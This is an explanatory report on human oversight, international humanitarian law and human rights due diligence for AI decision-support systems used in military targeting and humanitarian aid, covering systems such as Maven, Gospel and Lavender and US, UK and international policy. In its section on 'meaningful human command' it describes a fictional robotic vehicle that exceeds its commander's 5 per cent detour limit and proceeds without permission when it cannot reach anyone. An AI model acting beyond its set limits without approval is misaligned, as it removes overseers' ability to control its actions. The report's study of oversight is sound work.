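# Human oversight and human rights due diligence for AI used in armed conflict and crisis response

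## What are AI decision-support systems, and what law binds the people who use them?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives assessments, predictions or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to propose targets and plan attacks, and aid agencies use them to help decide who gets help and where. Because a bad output can lead to deaths in either setting, governments, lawyers and campaigners commonly propose two safeguards. One is human oversight, in which a person monitors the system's output and can question, change or reject it. The other is human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a state, company or agency looks for ways its activities may harm people's rights, acts to prevent that harm, tracks the results and reports on them. Heightened due diligence, which applies in armed conflict, also examines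 how the activity affects the conflict itself.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers built them largely out of intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a traditional system that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. The same numbers always produce the same answer, and anyone can check the formula. With machine learning, developers instead train a system on large amounts of data, and it picks up patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. This makes the system more adaptable, but the user often can't tell why a given input led to a given output.

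Some systems only describe, for instance by flagging trucks in a drone video. Others predict where an enemy unit will move, or recommend which building to strike first and with what weapon. A single product may do all of this. The term "decision support" remains in use, but Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software improves the user's judgement, and they find many instances where the software appears to have worsened it.

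### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons have existed for decades, and some need no AI. With Israel's Harpy, for example, a crew chooses an area and launches the weapon. The Harpy then searches for radar signals and flies into a radar that fits its programmed profile, without anyone approving that particular target.

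Project Maven is a US military programme that began in 2017 with software for sorting drone video, which people had previously reviewed by hand. By 2019, American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of such video. The software marks objects in the footage, for example as probable vehicles, and nothing further happens until a person acts on the mark.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how a mistake leads to harm, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same error by a decision-support system harms no one until a person believes the output and acts on it, and the case for human oversight rests on this step between error and harm.

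When a system's output has no effect until a person approves it, the arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself and the person can only step in to stop it. Neither term indicates how good the check is. A person in the loop may have the time, training and evidence to refuse, or may approve every output without examining it.

The same hardware can also be either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which it selects a target and an operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun add that an operator who passively approves every recommendation turns a decision-support system into a de facto autonomous weapon.

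For years, diplomats mostly discussed autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the discussion began to widen in 2023, and reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine then drew policymakers' attention to decision-support systems in particular.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces plan attacks in a series of steps called the targeting cycle. In a typical cycle, they collect data, nominate a target, verify it, estimate the civilian harm, approve the strike, carry it out and assess the results. Each country's doctrine divides the cycle slightly differently, and in practice the steps overlap and repeat. Suppose an army suspects that the enemy is using a house in a town as a command post.

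*Collecting data.* Drones, satellites and intercepted calls produce far more material than analysts can review, so AI is an obvious tool for sorting it. The American company Palantir sells MetaConstellation, a platform that combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors and social media, tracks objects in them and alerts users when a condition they have set is met. Another company, Primer, markets software that translates intercepted Russian speech and summarizes it in bullet points. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's without scrutiny. In the example, the software might detect unusual radio traffic near the house.

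Some systems nominate targets, meaning that they put forward a person, object or place for attack before anyone has checked and approved it. The Israeli military's Gospel system reportedly does this for buildings and its Lavender system for people, scoring each person on data such as phone metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address. A high score means that someone's data resemble those of known suspects, which is not the same as evidence that the person fights. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence staff. Maven has also moved well beyond sorting video. In the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used it with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence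 in the Military Domain* (2026).

*Verifying.* Analysts now have to check whether the house really is a command post. AI can gather everything on file about the address, but if that file already contains another system's output, the check is less independent than it looks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect people in armed conflict, warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that when several systems feed one process, an error in one can cascade through all of it.

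To estimate civilian harm, planners work out who else is in or near the house and what a given bomb would do to them. Some states already use computers to make this estimate, which their commanders use alongside other information. One US startup has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition. The ICRC also sees protective uses, such as tools that track where civilians are or recognise a red cross on a roof and alert the troops.

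In the approval step, a commander decides whether to approve a target. Most people picture this step when they hear "human in the loop", but by then the earlier steps, and whatever software was used in them, have determined which houses the commander considers and what the file on each one contains. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, so oversight that begins with the commander's approval misses most of the work.

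Autonomous weapons belong only to the striking step, but decision-support systems can also play a part in it by tracking a target until the last minute. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly used mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person had arrived at a given place.

*Assessing.* Afterwards, software can help analysts judge the damage and write the report on the attack.

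AI decision-support systems appeal to militaries largely because of their speed. The British Army tested a digital targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Most of the time saved would come from the steps before the strike, which are the steps the law regulates most closely.

### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (published by the ICRC), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Articles 51 and 57 matter most here.

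Under the rule of *distinction*, armed forces may attack fighters and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The house in the example becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. In cases of doubt, the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house is not being used for military purposes. This requirement is hard to apply to software that deals in probabilities, because the Protocol gives no percentage at which doubt ends. Somebody has to decide whether a score of 80 is enough, and that decision is a legal judgement even if it looks like a technical setting.

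*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. An attack is unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test looks at what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the actual outcome does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful. The test also compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. A program can estimate that eight people are in the building next to a command post at night, but deciding whether eight deaths would be excessive takes a judgment that no amount of data can reduce to a calculation.

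The third rule, *precautions*, is the most practical of the set. Under article 57 armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, and those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive;
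- give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- pick the target that endangers civilians least, where several would bring a similar advantage.

Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, stresses that attackers must take constant care and exhaust feasible precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. If an army could feasibly wait until nearby civilians have left, or use a smaller bomb, it must do so rather than fire just because the software's casualty estimate seems tolerable.

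By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to Wikipedia's article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Israel has not joined, and the United States and Iran signed in 1977 but never ratified. However, the ICRC notes in its online casebook that the rules on the conduct of hostilities are also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty and covers civil wars as well as wars between states.

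### What "feasible" means

Much depends on how "feasible" is interpreted, but the Protocol does not define the word because its negotiators could not agree on a definition. The accepted meaning comes from statements that Belgium, Canada, the United Kingdom and others made when they ratified the Protocol. Feasible means "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances of the moment, whether military or humanitarian. Later weapons treaties adopted the same wording.

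Griffiths (2021), in *Feasible precautions during urban attacks*, applies the duty to take feasible precautions to the use of drones. An army that has no drones does not break the law by failing to use them, and a dust storm may ground the drones of an army that has them. In either case, the commander still cannot fire blindly, and ground troops may be able to scout the house instead. Griffiths judges the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done in the same circumstances.

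AI affects what is feasible in two opposite ways. A tool that shows where civilians are makes more precautions possible, and an army that has one will find it harder to explain not using it. But the speed of AI-assisted targeting leaves less time for checking. Human Rights Watch argues that time pressure is no excuse when the army itself chose the pace. The definition of "feasible" does not settle the matter, since it refers to all circumstances and does not mention who created them. Still, the reasonable commander standard supports Human Rights Watch's view. A commander who had an hour to verify the house but used one minute, because the system had 200 more nominations waiting, did not run out of time in any ordinary sense.

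### The rules bind people

All these duties fall on people and the states they serve. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC's position is that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. Software cannot commit a war crime or stand trial for one. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets people rely on automated tools when making these judgements, but only within limits. Those limits are unsettled.

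Some lawyers go further and read article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring a human to perform it, so a good enough machine might one day do it instead. Even if they are right, the user of a decision-support system still bears the legal duties, because by definition that user makes the decision.

### Human rights law in war

Human rights law still applies during armed conflict. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right to life continues to apply in hostilities, and that humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary. The legality of a strike therefore mostly depends on the same question under both bodies of law. Human rights law adds more to humanitarian law before and after the attack.

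A system that scores people on their phone records affects the privacy of a whole population, because it needs everyone's records, including those of the great majority who will never be on any list. Human rights law requires the collection of such data to be necessary and proportionate and to serve a specific legitimate aim. Human Rights Watch argues that an army must not use data that was gathered for one purpose and then repurposed without such an aim. A model trained on skewed data can also threaten the right to non-discrimination, because it can go wrong more often for one ethnic group, or for men of a certain age, and the user may see no sign of it. The right to a remedy is hard to exercise, because a family that wants to know why a bomb hit its house has to get past military secrecy, the supplier's trade secrets and a model whose output even its operators may be unable to explain.

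Companies also have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles, the 2011 UN standard on business and human rights. They should avoid causing or contributing to abuses and address the risks linked to their products and business relationships. In *When algorithms go to war*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX applies the standard to suppliers of military AI and calls on them to carry out due diligence so that their products do not contribute to violations.

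### AI in aid

Humanitarian agencies use decision support too. Software can compare satellite images to map which buildings a bombardment or an earthquake has destroyed, forecast floods early enough to move people and supplies, score households to select who receives cash, or answer displaced people's questions through a chatbot. The same image analysis can help an air force assess a strike or a relief team find people under rubble. But humanitarian errors differ from military ones, since a wrong score can leave a hungry family off the list of recipients and a wrong map can send trucks to the wrong district. The rules on attack do not cover these errors, so the people affected have to rely on human rights law and on whatever due diligence the agency did before it started using the system.

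## What makes human oversight of a targeting recommendation meaningful?

An officer who approves a strike without opening the file is still a human in the loop, but does not exercise what is usually called "meaningful human control". This standard requires a person's part in a use of force to be informed, deliberate and effective, not just formal. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and needs some adjustment to fit software that only gives advice.

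### From autonomous weapons to advice

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be legal provided the system assessed the rules of war properly. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, responded to this contradiction in *Killer Robots* (2013). It pointed out that somebody always sets a few parameters before launching even a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing. The group asked instead for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*.

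The advocacy group Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need information about the target's surroundings, the likely effects of the weapon, and why anyone or anything suggested this object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group had robots in mind, but its requirement to know why an object was suggested as a target applies just as well to targets nominated by Gospel or Lavender.

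In November 2013, diplomats met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group Article 36 asked them, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), at what point human control stops being meaningful. The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" caught on, but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people often left out "over individual attacks", so that the phrase could refer to control over a weapon, over some of its functions, or over each attack.

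Whether human oversight of a decision-support system is meaningful depends a lot on whether a person must control only the software or the attack itself. Every decision-support system meets the first standard, because its output does nothing until somebody acts on it. The second requires the person to know enough about the target and the people there to make a decision, and clicking "approve" is no evidence that they do. Zhou and Greipl, a legal adviser at the ICRC and a researcher at the Geneva Academy, apply this stricter standard to decision support. In a 2024 post on the ICRC's blog, they write that a system's output may inform a legal judgement but must not replace it. They call someone who launches an attack based on the output alone a "human rubber stamp".

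### Tracking and tracing

By 2018, many scholars and policymakers had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop a theory of it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of everyday moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see every reason to help a person lying in the street and still be unable to go outside, so the process fails to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the account to processes that run partly through machines and propose two conditions, tracking and tracing.

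*Tracking* means that the whole process leading to an attack responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant people's moral reasons. For the part about facts, they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Take again the house that an army suspects of being a command post. The army's method of finding out tracks the truth if:

- the method would indicate a command post if there were one;
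- the method would not indicate a command post if there were none.

The software needs to be right reliably, not just once. Suppose it nominates a house because of heavy radio traffic, and there is a command post inside. If a taxi dispatcher in the same house would have produced similar traffic and the same nomination, the software was right by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very reliably, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. They accept that a probabilistic system can pass if it is reliable enough for the purpose.

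The process must also respond to changes in the reasons for or against a strike. If a family moves back into the house overnight, the commander has a new reason to hold fire, and the process should give a different result in the morning. This condition applies to the people and the software together, so a good reviewer can make up for a bad model. To do so, the reviewer needs evidence beyond the software's score, such as fresh drone footage showing taxis coming and going that the software didn't account for.

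*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what its effects may be, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must understand both. Suppose the developers know that their model confuses dispatchers with headquarters, but assume the commander will deal with this. The commander accepts responsibility for the strike, but believes the software has already screened out civilian radio users. Nobody meets the condition, even though a person approved the attack and everyone acted in good faith.

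People can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice, like a driver who was too drunk to react but who chose to drink. A reviewer who had no real chance to catch an error may therefore bear less responsibility for it than whoever designed the review.

An acknowledged limit of the theory is that meaningful control doesn't make an attack lawful. A commander who knows that the software can't tell dispatchers from headquarters, and who uses it anyway because an unlawful strike would be useful, has meaningful control over that strike. Such control ensures that somebody is culpable and gives someone the chance to prevent harm. The theory also doesn't specify how long an army's review should take or what should be on the reviewer's screen.

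### What a reviewer needs

The ICRC and academic lawyers offer more practical guidance, including sixteen recommendations on military decision support in the ICRC's 2025 submission. Their conditions are easiest to judge from the position of a reviewer looking at the nomination of the house as a target.

The reviewer needs enough time to carry out every other check. The ICRC recommends that armies maintain "tactical patience", which may mean slowing down at certain points so that people can deliberate. Dorsey suggests building fixed decision points into the targeting cycle and allowing more time where the stakes are higher. A reviewer without enough time checks only what is quick to check, such as whether the coordinates match the address.

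Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets a day. At 20 seconds each, about what Israeli officers reportedly spent on some of Lavender's nominations, one person could review them all in roughly 5.6 hours, less than a single shift. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 500 hours.

| Time per nomination | Person-hours for 1,000 nominations | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
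| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 |

These figures assume that nobody takes a break and that no file needs a second opinion. The 30 minutes is only an illustration, since neither Additional Protocol I nor the ICRC sets a minimum, and a known radar site in a desert may need less time than a house in a town. Ten reviewers working eight-hour days have 4.8 minutes for each of 1,000 daily nominations. If each file needs half an hour, they can review 160 a day, and the other 840 have to wait. Software can easily produce more nominations, but each one still takes up a reviewer's time. An army that buys a faster system without adding reviewers therefore reduces the time available to review each nomination, even if unintentionally.

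Time to review a recommendation is of little use without independent information. The ICRC holds that a system's output must never be the sole basis for a legal assessment, and that users must cross-check it against all other intelligence reasonably available. Zhou and Greipl likewise want users to be able to compare the output with data from another source. A file can look well supported even when all its evidence comes from one source. For example, a reviewer might open the nomination for a house and find a map, a summary and a threat score, all based on the same radio intercepts. Reading all three takes longer than reading one but adds no independent evidence. Footage of who enters and leaves the house would count as a second source, because it could contradict the intercepts.

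Reviewers also have to know which errors the system tends to make and in what conditions its developers tested it, though they don't need to follow the mathematics. The ICRC asks developers to record the limits of their testing and make that record available to users, including when they have tested a system only in simulations. It also warns that training data can become outdated soon after a war begins, because the enemy changes its behaviour. A reviewer who knows none of this may read a score of 87 as an 87 per cent chance that a house is a command post, when the score may measure only how closely the house resembles earlier targets.

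Much of this understanding has to come from training. The ICRC recommends specific instruction on how a system produces its output, followed by continuing exercises in realistic settings. It wants this training to cover automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output and to miss what the machine has not flagged. A badly trained reviewer may know how to operate the program but never have seen it make a mistake, which exercises could fix by including nominations that the instructors know to be wrong. Dorsey also warns that commanders who keep following a system's recommendations may gradually lose the ability to make the assessment themselves, which would leave them less able to step in when the system fails.

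A reviewer who spots a problem must be able to reject the recommendation without being punished for it. The ICRC says that interfaces should let users challenge the output, and that armies should have a process for suspending a system that proves unreliable. These recommendations cover the software and the procedure, but not what happens to the person who objects. Oversight by definition includes the power to reject, and that power means little if using it damages a career. The workflow may also discourage rejection, for example if approving takes one click but rejecting takes a written justification and a call to an impatient superior. If the unit also measures its staff by the number of targets they process, most people will soon learn to approve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will allow them to do what they ought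 to do. A junior reviewer who finds that it won't may have no way to act on the discovery, in which case the responsibility belongs to people higher in the chain of command.

Finally, reviewers should record their reasons. The ICRC recommends reviews after an operation that examine how reliable the output was and how users responded to it. Investigators can't do this from a log that contains only a name, a time and the word "approved". They need to know what the reviewer looked at, what evidence pointed the other way, and why the reviewer still judged the target to be a military objective. Writing this down takes time, and busy reviewers will paste the same sentence into every file. Even then, an investigator could learn a good deal about the quality of the review if one shift produced 200 identical justifications.

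### Why proportionality resists calculation

Even a reviewer who has all of this and confirms that the house is a command post must still judge whether the strike would be proportionate, and the software's estimate of eight deaths next door isn't enough to decide that.

Dorsey traces the wish to settle such questions with numbers to the Vietnam War, when the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The inputs were subjective, people manipulated the data, and the scores didn't reflect conditions on the ground. Dorsey sees this as an example of the "quantification fallacy", the assumption that whatever is hard to measure doesn't matter.

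A more recent example is the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a US commander needed higher-level approval for a strike. The cut-off was reportedly 30 in some operations and zero in others. It determined only who had to approve a strike and wasn't meant to indicate whether the strike was lawful. Dorsey worries that it influenced the legal judgement anyway, through anchoring bias. An officer with the number 30 in mind may see nothing wrong with an estimate of 12 deaths, even if a smaller bomb would reduce it to two. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey fears that decision-support systems will revive the same habit at greater speed.

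The Asser Institute's *New Publication on Human Machine Interaction, Human Agency, and Proportionality* (2023) introduces an article by the legal researcher Taylor Woodcock, who concludes that software would not be fit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. One of Woodcock's arguments is that a machine-learning model would base its recommendation on how closely an attack resembles the cases in its training data, whereas the law requires an assessment of each attack in its own circumstances. Another is that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so two reasonable commanders can reach different conclusions. Woodcock also argues that the decision involves valuing human life, which software can't do because it has no experience of life or death.

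Some lawyers disagree and think programmers could one day build in criteria for proportionality, such as conservative limits on civilian harm. Technical progress has also weakened part of Woodcock's argument. A current language model can read a file about a particular attack and discuss its circumstances, so it is harder to argue that software can only match patterns from the past.

The lack of a common unit is a more lasting objection, because it makes such a system very hard to test. Developers can check a casualty estimate against the number of people who died, but they have no list of past attacks with agreed answers on whether the harm was excessive. A model trained on commanders' decisions would learn from everything they approved, including attacks they should have refused.

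Another risk is that the law itself shifts to suit the tools. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that military use of AI is already pushing the relatively open-ended rules on targeting in this direction.

Casualty estimates are still useful for comparing ways to achieve the same military result. If a large bomb at noon would probably kill eight civilians and a small one at night would probably kill two, a commander can see that the second is better without weighing lives against military advantage. If the second option is feasible, the rule on precautions requires it, and the proportionality question then concerns two deaths instead of eight.

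Estimates can also help armies learn. Dorsey recommends that they assess the same kinds of harm before and after each strike. If planners predict an average of two deaths per strike and investigators keep finding six, the planners know that their method underestimates deaths and that they must correct for this next time.

People reviewing an estimate need to know what it leaves out and how uncertain it is. According to Dorsey, existing models often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects, such as the loss of infrastructure that people depend on. A single figure also hides uncertainty. The same forecast may be reported as "eight" or as "somewhere between two and thirty", and people in a command post would discuss it very differently depending on which they were given.

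### Judgement, involvement and command

Instead of "control", the United States prefers to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the United Kingdom of "context-appropriate human involvement". Both phrases recognise that the right kind of oversight varies. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to react, so it has to do most of its thinking earlier, when it decides where and when to switch on its automatic defences, whereas the planners of a strike on a house may have days. "Judgment" is arguably also a better word than "control" for what the law requires, since an officer can have perfect control of a launch button without having thought about the target.

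An army can describe almost any arrangement as "appropriate", including 20 seconds per target, unless someone specifies what the context requires. "Involvement" is an even weaker standard, because a person who approves recommendations without checking them is still involved. "Meaningful" is no more precise until someone attaches conditions to it.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace "control" altogether. They report that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has already moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but they think the debate should go further. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed that people set limits for a machine in advance, much as patients write directives about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base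 their version on mission command, in which commanders set the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In their proposal the subordinate can be a machine, and accountability rests on the military unit and its chain of command instead of on one operator's ability to intervene.

They illustrate this with a fictional robotic vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back if a change would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to ask for permission but has no signal, so it goes ahead. The commander approves the detour once the message arrives.

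The case for this model is partly practical, since an enemy can jam the link that direct control depends on, and constant supervision cancels out the machine's speed advantage. Armies also have long experience of holding commanders responsible for what their subordinates do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer some support, since they accept that people can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time. But they doubt that commanders will in practice understand such systems well enough to meet the tracing condition. Hepworth and colleagues themselves concede that the mutual trust behind mission command doesn't carry over to machines, and that designing reliable limits remains an unsolved problem.

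The proposal concerns autonomous machines and applies only partly to targeting advice. It is right that much of the power lies with commanders, who decide how many nominations reach the reviewers each day, what score a nomination needs, and which kinds of building require a second source. A reviewer with 20 seconds per file can't change any of that. But the vehicle's detour was acceptable largely because the commander could approve it afterwards or could have called the vehicle back, whereas a strike on the wrong house can't be undone. The people who plan or decide on a particular attack also still have the legal duty to verify its target, however carefully their commander has set the limits.

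## What do governments and international bodies require today?

Additional Protocol I requires people who plan an attack to verify the target, but it has no provision on how they should check advice from software. Governments have since written more specific rules about the human role. Most of the binding rules concern autonomous weapons, and the rules broad enough to cover decision-support systems are mostly voluntary. The European Union has a detailed law on human oversight of AI, but it exempts armed forces.

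### The United States

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons that the defence department adopted in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Among other things, they check whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

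The directive binds the department's staff as an order from their superiors. It isn't a statute, so the department can rewrite it without congressional approval, and it gives the victims of a strike no rights.

The directive regulates only weapons, so it covers decision-support software only in limited cases. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and it may include software that finds possible targets and ranks them for the operator. But if the same software runs on a separate planning platform such as Maven, the platform is hard to classify as a weapon, so the directive probably does not cover it.

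In January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy that ordered it to adopt AI much faster. The strategy left Directive 3000.09 in place, including its rule on human judgment. However, it also gave a team of officials the power to waive requirements that don't come from statute. The directive is one of these, so the officials could now waive that rule.

A reviewer's options also depend on what the department asked for when it bought the system. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's standard route for buying software. They followed two hypothetical purchases, one of an AI system and one of conventional software, through the planning phase and noted whether the official documents gave explicit, partial or no guidance at each step.

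The documents covered staged software delivery and general cybersecurity well. They gave weak or no guidance on managing training data, tracing where a model came from, deciding when to retrain it and detecting when its performance declines. They only partly covered human oversight. The department's guidance on oversight is in supplemental documents rather than in the steps and paperwork that a programme office must complete. Each office has to interpret that guidance itself, and Lugo and Davis expect inconsistent results. They recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI.

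Lugo and Davis tested documents, not a real programme, so they can't say how often an office neglects oversight. But their analysis shows how one might, since a manager could complete every step in the main instruction without specifying what evidence a reviewer will see or how the reviewer can reject a recommendation. The documents also date from November 2025 or earlier, before the department told its staff to speed up.

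### The United Kingdom

British ministers make a more general commitment. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, a website of parliamentary records, the Ministry of Defence promises "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", from development through to use, whenever it deploys autonomous weapons. It also says the UK does not intend to develop "fully autonomous" systems that operate without human intervention in the chain of command and control.

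How much that promise rules out depends on how "autonomous" is defined. The United States uses the usual, broad definition. Enemark told a parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the British government has used a much stricter one, which required an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". A drone that hunts for tanks without such understanding would not count as autonomous, so a government could build one and still keep its promise. According to Forces News, James Cartlidge, an earlier defence minister, told MPs that the UK did not rule out AI in weapons but required human involvement in any that "identify, select and attack targets".

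These statements don't mention software that only recommends targets. The ministry's internal rules on AI, published in 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, cover such software because they apply to all AI in defence. They require senior officers to take responsibility for its use but don't set a minimum time or a standard of evidence for checking a recommendation.

Critics have complained for years that British policy lacks detail. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* objected that the policy did not address limits on how long and over what area a system operates, or whether users understand the target profiles that trigger an attack. The second omission matters just as much for decision support, where reviewers also need to know what the software looks for. The legal scholar Daragh Murray argued before a UK Parliament committee that definitions focused on a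 single autonomous weapon will be too narrow if AI is spread across the whole targeting cycle.

In 2026 the criticism shifted to whether the government was abandoning its own policy. *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire*, a post on the blog of the aviation company MiGFlug, reports that the Defence Investment Plan of 30 June allows some future weapons to strike without a person approving each target. Barrientos's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* reports that the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested there might be exceptional circumstances for taking humans out of targeting decisions. Critics dislike the policy's term "context-appropriate" because it is flexible enough to cover a weapon whose operator set limits in advance, so neither report would prove a breach.

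The government has also changed its internal checks. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* describes a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development that is exempt from some standard financial and procedural controls. The ministry has also replaced its AI ethics panel with an "expert" advisory group. In October, *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) raised further concerns about secrecy and reliance on private contractors. These are campaigners' accounts, and the new advisory group might be stricter than the panel it replaced. But this is hard to check from outside, which gives some support to the concern about secrecy.

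### China

China has set out its position mostly in diplomatic papers. In a 2018 paper, it proposed counting a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it met five criteria. Three of them required that the weapon operate without human involvement throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, and learn and extend its abilities beyond what people expected.

A ban on weapons that can't be switched off would constrain China very little, because few armies would want such weapons. It also wouldn't cover any decision-support system, because these involve a person by definition.

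### Voluntary commitments

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers decision support as well as weapons. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agreed that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of military AI. They also agreed to train people who use a system or approve its use to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. Finally, they agreed to make sure that someone can switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

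These commitments resemble the ICRC's conditions for a competent reviewer, but they aren't binding, and nobody checks whether states keep them. Human Rights Watch objects to the language of "responsibility", which it considers so abstract that it may hide states' existing duties under international law. The objection has some force, because a state could endorse the declaration, give its staff a day's training on automation bias, and still allow them 20 seconds per target. The United States, the declaration's sponsor, has suspended its work on it, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

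The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The summits include companies and researchers as well as governments, and cover military AI in general, including decision support. The first was in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul in 2024, where about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that called for appropriate human involvement in military AI. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the final document. The United States had backed the Seoul document but did not sign the one from A Coruña, and China signed neither.

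Kenya has announced that it will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, though many observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. Just Security describes this as a chance to involve more countries of the global south. Russia, which the organisers have not invited since its invasion of Ukraine, calls the process "destructive" and an attempt by a narrow group of states to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

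### The General Assembly and the Geneva exchanges

Almost every state has a seat in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions don't bind them as a treaty does. Until recently, its debates on military AI were about autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, which UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* calls a landmark because it asked states to examine military AI beyond weapon systems. Afina and Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, note that the resolution recognises both the opportunities and the risks. It affirms that international law applies to military AI and invites views on the subject, which led the ICRC to write its 2025 submission. It does not specify what a person must do before acting on an AI system's recommendation.

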